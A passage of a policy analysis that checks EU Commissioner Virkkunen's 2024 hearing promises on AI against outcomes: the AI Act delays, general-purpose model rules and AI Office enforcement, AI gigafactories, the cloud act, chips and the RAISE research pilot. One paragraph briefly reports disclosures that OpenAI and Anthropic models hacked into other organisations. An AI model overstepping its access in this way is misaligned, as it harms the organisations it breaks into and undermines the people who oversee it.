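Standards matter because the Act sets its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires companies to ensure human oversight but does not give engineers a detailed test for it. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a system that meets it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without one, a company has to interpret the law itself and risks a fine if the regulator disagrees. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then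 a new one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on how AI companies manage quality, came out only in October 2026.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission originally wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems such as software that sorts job applications. Parliament insisted on fixed dates, and the final law includes them.

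| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
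| A test environment for AI companies in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The negotiators added the new ban after a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to "undress" others in photographs. They also compromised on the date for machine-readable marks. The Commission had proposed February 2027 and Parliament November 2026, Pinsent Masons reported.

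The law also changes some of the duties themselves, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release on the final vote sets out. Makers of machinery that contains AI now follow only the safety rules for machinery. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. Some exemptions for small companies now extend to slightly larger ones. Developers may process personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. The AI Office has also taken over from national authorities as the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains.

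Kokalari and McNamara were Parliament's lead negotiators. The two responsible committees backed their draft in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament backed it on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Support had fallen by 16 June, when Parliament approved the deal with the governments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The right-wing Patriots for Europe had tried to have the deal rejected, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that most French liberals and Socialists abstained. The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

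### Simplification or delay?

Virkkunen can fairly say she did not abandon the Act. The law firm Steptoe (2026) noted that the omnibus suspended none of the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models. Most transparency rules began on schedule in August, and the list of bans grew. McNamara, who had pressed her on civil liberties in 2024, defended the deal as "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Enforcing the high-risk rules without standards would have hurt small companies most, because they can least afford lawyers to interpret vague requirements. Virkkunen had promised "timely and predictable implementation" in her written answers, and a fixed start in 2027 is more predictable than one in 2026 that nobody was ready for.

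But she had also promised speed, and she had reassured Dahl by pointing to the part of the Act that the omnibus later delayed by 16 months. Until December 2027, an employer can use hiring software that has not met the Act's standards for data quality and human oversight. She already knew about the problem in 2024, when she wrote that there was "no time to lose" on standards and that she would assess how the Commission could deliver them, "preferably within the existing standardisation system". The Act also allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Both missed deadlines fell within her first nine months in office, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to move the dates. It is also doubtful that the postponement gave companies predictability, because it took effect six days before the duties were due to start, when careful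 companies had already spent money preparing for August.

A postponement is also hard to call simplification, because most companies will face much the same requirements when the high-risk rules take effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time. Kokalari's own description was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

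The changes for machinery and smaller companies simplify the law, but they are minor compared with the delay. Virkkunen broke her promise of swift implementation for high-risk systems but kept it for general-purpose models, which MEPs had barely asked her about. The delay for high-risk systems was probably the right choice by the time MEPs voted on it, because the standards still did not exist, which was partly the Commission's fault.

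### Severe risks from the most capable models

No MEP at the hearing asked about severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with building weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. McNamara asked about foundation models, but in relation to competition. When speakers mentioned "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the dangers of such models, they were talking about social media.

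The written answers do not fill the gap. IMCO asked how Virkkunen would reconcile innovation with the "trustworthiness and safety of AI" to benefit consumers and businesses. She replied that trust and excellence were "two sides of the same coin" and that the Act provided guardrails. She mentioned the code of practice for general-purpose models, which spells out how developers can meet their duties, only in her answer on copyright. She raised human control only in relation to weapons, but there she did commit to seeking binding international agreements on meaningful human control over the critical functions of military systems.

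This was a serious omission, especially as the Act's duties on systemic risks were due to start within nine months and independent experts were drafting the code for the AI Office. The Office published their first draft two days after the hearing. MEPs could have asked how strict the code would be, who would test the models and what the Office would do if a developer refused to cooperate.

The final code was published in July 2025 and includes a chapter on safety and security. The duties began to apply on 2 August. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

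For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking the rules. The AI Office can now demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days before these powers took effect, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations, Anthropic's during testing (Fortune, 2026). *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents were on the September agenda of the European AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives. Four months is too short to judge how the Office will use its powers.

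It is already disputed whether the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. At the 2024 hearing, Virkkunen volunteered her staffing figures when Christel Schaldemose of the Social Democrats asked about the Digital Services Act. In 2026, after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, the MEP Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. He had wanted less regulatory activity in 2024. Virkkunen replied that more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Earlier that year, while the omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare had called the Office "significantly underresourced" and cited a recommendation by the think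 tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July, Fortune reported that another 38 people were joining the Office.

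## 2024: questions on computing power, chips and research

Virkkunen's portfolio also covered the computers, chips and data Europe would need to develop its own AI. She told MEPs that 80% of Europe's digital technology came from outside the EU, and that she wanted to turn Europe into an "AI continent". She had already used that phrase in her written answers, and Euronews used it in the headline *Incoming tech commissioner wants EU to become AI continent* (2024). Her plan for this had five parts.

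| Measure | Problem | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | Start-ups and researchers lacked access to computers powerful enough to train AI models | Kept. The EU's supercomputing partnership chose seven sites in December 2024 and had 19 by October 2025 |
| Apply AI strategy | Only 8% of EU businesses used AI | Kept. The Commission adopted it on 8 October 2025, with about €1 billion in funding |
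| Data strategy | AI developers need data for training, but companies left most industrial data unused | Kept. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Europe had a third of the data centres of the United States, and a few mostly foreign companies dominated its cloud market | Late, and not yet law |
| AI Research Council | Europe's AI researchers, money and computers were scattered across many countries | A much smaller pilot, RAISE, began in November 2025 |

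The two strategies were the easiest promises to keep because the Commission can adopt a strategy without a vote in Parliament or governments' agreement. A strategy also places no duties on anyone, and most of the money for Apply AI came from existing programmes.

Several MEPs questioned what these measures would achieve. Paulius Saudargas, a Lithuanian member of the EPP, said Europe still looked like an "AI-uninhabited island". Virkkunen admitted her list might sound "a little bit bureaucratic". Matthias Ecke, a German Social Democrat, asked what she wanted to have achieved by 2029, and told her not to answer with "some act and some strategy and some plan". She said an act was not always the answer but could bring researchers, industry and governments together. She named no goal for 2029. András László, a Hungarian member of Patriots for Europe, asked what share of the digital market European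 companies should have. She referred him to the EU's existing digital targets for 2030, which contain no such figure.

### AI Factories and gigafactories

An AI Factory combines a public supercomputer with experts, data and training. In her written answers, Virkkunen set a goal of launching at least five within 100 days. This was her most precise promise on AI, and it carried little risk. According to the European Parliament's verbatim report, she told Saudargas that seven proposals, involving 15 member states, had arrived the week before. The supercomputing partnership accepted all seven on 10 December 2024, the new Commission's tenth day in office. Their combined investment was about €1.5 billion.

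Getting the new machines running took longer than choosing their sites. They are also small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Jupiter, the German supercomputer that serves one of the AI Factories, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and opened in September 2025. Musk's company xAI had already put 100,000 into a single data centre in 2024. The AI Factories can help a start-up train a specialised model or a researcher run an experiment, but they can't give Europe a competitor to the largest American models.

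Von der Leyen tried to close that gap in February 2025 by announcing "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which Virkkunen had not mentioned at her hearing. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), the Commission first planned up to five and hoped to invite bids by the end of 2025, but it invited them only on 30 July 2026, when it raised the number to seven.

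The funding is still uncertain. The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money, including contributions from member states, and €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when bidding opened, according to Alina Maria Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, Andrei Stan reports in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026). Even if they are, Europe will reach xAI's 2024 chip count four years later, though with newer chips.

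At the hearing, Botenga asked Virkkunen for a budget and a timeline for a "euro-stack", a set of European digital services and infrastructure that would replace foreign ones. She gave neither, but said that the investments would "cost a lot" and that doing nothing would also be expensive.

She had answered his question about public money and dominant companies by pointing to competition law, but the problem starts when the machines are bought. The gigafactories will run on American chips, so a large part of the European money will go to American suppliers, above all Nvidia. Europe has little choice at the moment, because no European company makes a comparable chip. The purchases will give European developers computing power under European control, but will not reduce Europe's dependence on these suppliers.

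### Would European cloud firms benefit?

Supercomputers are useful for training a model, but companies usually adapt it to their own needs and run it on ordinary cloud services, that is, on computers rented in someone else's data centre. The Cloud and AI Development Act was supposed to fill this gap. In her written answers, Virkkunen compared it to the Chips Act and gave it three aims: energy-efficient computing, large investments in new kinds of cloud and AI facilities, and secure cloud services. She also promised a single EU cloud policy for public authorities, with common requirements for tenders and an EU-run marketplace, because small providers struggled with different rules in each country.

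Alexandra Geese, the German Green who had questioned Vestager about bias in 2019, asked whether European cloud companies could thrive under the act. She argued that data stored in Europe was not safe if the company storing it had to obey foreign law, and that European providers were rapidly losing market share. Her claim about market share was partly out of date. European providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 but then stopped falling, according to Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm.

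Virkkunen replied that helping European providers was "really the main purpose" of the initiative. In her more cautious written answers, she called it important to "remain open to third-country providers" and saw a case for "sovereign cloud" services only in particularly sensitive uses. If that is the policy, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep most of the market. Carlo Ciccioli, an Italian member of the ECR group, asked how she would avoid shutting out trusted foreign partners. She told him that public authorities could do a lot for European providers by buying from them, but she did not say whether the law would require them to.

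Geese had also asked for a strategy on technological sovereignty within six months, based on a scientific study, and for a way to measure whether public money produced results. Virkkunen praised open standards, which Geese had also mentioned, but did not commit to either request.

In April 2025 the Commission said it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and would propose the cloud act in late 2025 or early 2026. It missed that date, and the act was still not law in December 2026. The first Chips Act, which Virkkunen praised at the hearing as the product of "super-fast" negotiations, took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, even a cloud act proposed in mid-2026 would take effect in 2028, when her term has less than two years left.

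The Commission has used its own budget to support sovereign cloud services. In October 2025 it opened a €180 million tender, scoring bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. The tender helps the winners but is too small to change the market.

### Energy

Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, said that the energy demand of data centres and AI Factories could triple by 2030. He asked Virkkunen to use the cloud act to make public investment in them conditional on net-zero climate goals. She promised to require the best available technology and had earlier told Geese that the act would contain ambitious sustainability targets, but she did not accept a net-zero condition. Efficiency rules limit the energy a data centre needs for a given task, but total consumption can still rise if Europe builds more data centres.

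Giorgio Gori, an Italian Social Democrat, returned to the subject in the final round. He complained that her mission letter and written answers paid too little attention to the energy use of AI, and asked how she would protect household bills and make sure the grid could cope. He was a little unfair about the written answers, in which she had promised to support energy labels for data centres and minimum standards for new ones, and to help data centres reuse their heat and adjust their demand to the grid's needs.

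She then told him that the information and communications technology (ICT) sector used "about 70%" of the world's electricity and that this was about to double, which is impossible. She probably meant 7%. The Commission's 2022 action plan on digitalising the energy system, which she cited in her written answers, gave the sector's share as about 7% and projected that it would reach 13% by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, which are only part of the sector, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It expected their consumption in the EU to grow by about two thirds by 2030, from 70 to 115 terawatt-hours, well short of the tripling that Van Lanschot feared.

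Nobody corrected her slip. Gori had no right to a follow-up, and the next MEP asked about investment. The slip did little harm, but she also left out household bills and said nothing specific about the grid. She came closest to Van Lanschot's condition when she said that new investments needed clean energy.

### The 20% target for chips

The EU wants to make 20% of the world's semiconductors by 2030, measured by value. Virkkunen kept this target at her hearing. She acknowledged to Jussi Saramo, a Finnish member of The Left, that Europe's share was below 10%, and she told Botenga that production would have to quadruple because the world market was growing so fast.

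Oliver Schenk, a German member of the EPP, asked Virkkunen how she would change the Chips Act to reach the target. He listed successes, such as the factory that Taiwan's TSMC was building in Germany, but said that other projects had failed because money alone was not enough. A chip factory also needs researchers, trained workers and suppliers nearby. Virkkunen agreed and said she wanted to strengthen design and manufacturing, especially of very advanced chips, which she called the "missing part" of the European industry. In her written answers, she also mentioned pilot production lines, where companies can test new processes, and an online design platform for start-ups.

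She also told Schenk that the Chips Act had been a success because "80 billion of investments has been done". She had written only that it had "attracted around EUR 80 billion in projects", and another MEP had just reminded her that a project is not yet an investment. Arno Bausemer of the far-right ESN group asked whether she would help save the factory that Intel had promised to build in Magdeburg with €10 billion in German subsidies. She talked about agriculture, which he had mentioned in a joke about potato chips, and about Europe's dependence on imports, but not about Intel. The company cancelled the factory in July 2025.

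In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* that the EU was very unlikely to reach a 20% share. It cited the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. It also found that the Commission controlled €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the estimated €86 billion in Chips Act funding, with governments and companies to provide the rest. By comparison, the world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion for 2020 to 2023.

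The Commission had published that forecast in July 2024, four months before the hearing. Virkkunen did not tell MEPs that the EU was on course for about 12%, and none of them asked for the figure. She deserves some credit for calling the target "very, very challenging", but she understated the difficulty, since her future department expected to miss the target by more than eight percentage points.

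The target is also the wrong measure for AI, because it covers chips of every kind. TSMC's German factory will make chips mainly for cars and industrial machines. Europe could double its share of world production and still import every processor in its AI gigafactories. It would do better to concentrate on advanced chips, as Virkkunen suggested to Schenk, and on areas where it already leads, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

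At the hearing, Virkkunen said only that she would "consider additional actions" on chips. In September 2025 all 27 EU governments called for a revised Chips Act, and the Commission consulted the industry that autumn. The revision had not become law by December 2026.

### Zaharieva and the "CERN for AI"

Zaharieva's hearing, a week before Virkkunen's, had "few uncomfortable questions", according to Science|Business' *Research commissioner-designate breezes through soft Brussels grilling*. MEPs mostly asked about research budgets, paperwork and start-ups. In her opening statement, Zaharieva promised a strategy to increase the use of AI in science, and help in setting up the AI Research Council. Only Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Social Democrat, brought up that promise in the next two hours. She mentioned both the possibilities of AI in science and researchers' worries about it, then asked about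 gender equality.

One other question was relevant to the misuse of AI, though it did not mention AI. Oihane Agirregoitia Martínez, a Spanish member of Renew, asked how the Commission would supervise research on disruptive technologies that could also be abused or put to military use. Zaharieva said that EU-funded projects had to meet high ethical standards, but that researchers decided what happened to their inventions once they held the patents. "So this is the guarantee", she concluded, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing of Ekaterina Zaharieva* (2024). This is not a guarantee, because it leaves the decision to the researchers the Commission is supposed to supervise.

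Geese was the only MEP to question Zaharieva directly about AI, and did so in the last round. She referred to von der Leyen's "EUR 100 billion commitment" to a European AI initiative like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. She asked how Zaharieva would work on it with Virkkunen, how the EU would fund promising AI start-ups, and how it would limit the energy use of large language models.

Von der Leyen had made no such commitment. In her political guidelines of July 2024, she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", but she mentioned no sum. The comparison was also vague, because a research council usually just gives out grants, while CERN has its own site, staff and machines. CERN's member countries pay it more than a billion Swiss francs a year under an international treaty.

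Zaharieva neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. She said that many MEPs had asked her what the council would do, and that its purpose was to pool funding, computing power, data and skills, the four things AI needs. No member state had enough of all four on its own. She promised to consult scientists on a joint roadmap with Virkkunen and to commission a study of the options. She did not answer the questions about start-ups and energy. She was honest about how little the Commission had decided, but did not say whether the council would be a laboratory, a funding body or a committee. She had been no clearer in her written answers, where she said that it would build the "critical mass" Europe needed to keep its scientific edge.

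The Commission adopted the strategy for AI in science on 8 October 2025, the same day as Apply AI. In place of the council, it announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it describes as a virtual institute. RAISE supports research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences. Its pilot started in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Under the strategy, the Commission also set aside €600 million to give scientists more computing power, and it plans to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion.

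Zaharieva kept her promise of a strategy, and the Commission has started to pool resources. But RAISE has about a thousandth of the money that Geese mentioned and no laboratory of its own. In February 2025, von der Leyen applied the CERN comparison to gigafactories instead, when the Commission called its plan for them "akin to a CERN for AI". That fits slightly better, because the gigafactories will have large machines that many people can share. But companies will help to pay for them and will expect a return, while CERN is a public laboratory for basic research.

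RAISE could still grow, depending on the EU's next research programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the programme, nearly twice the current budget. That is less than the €200 billion Ehler had asked Zaharieva to secure, but she had promised only an increase.
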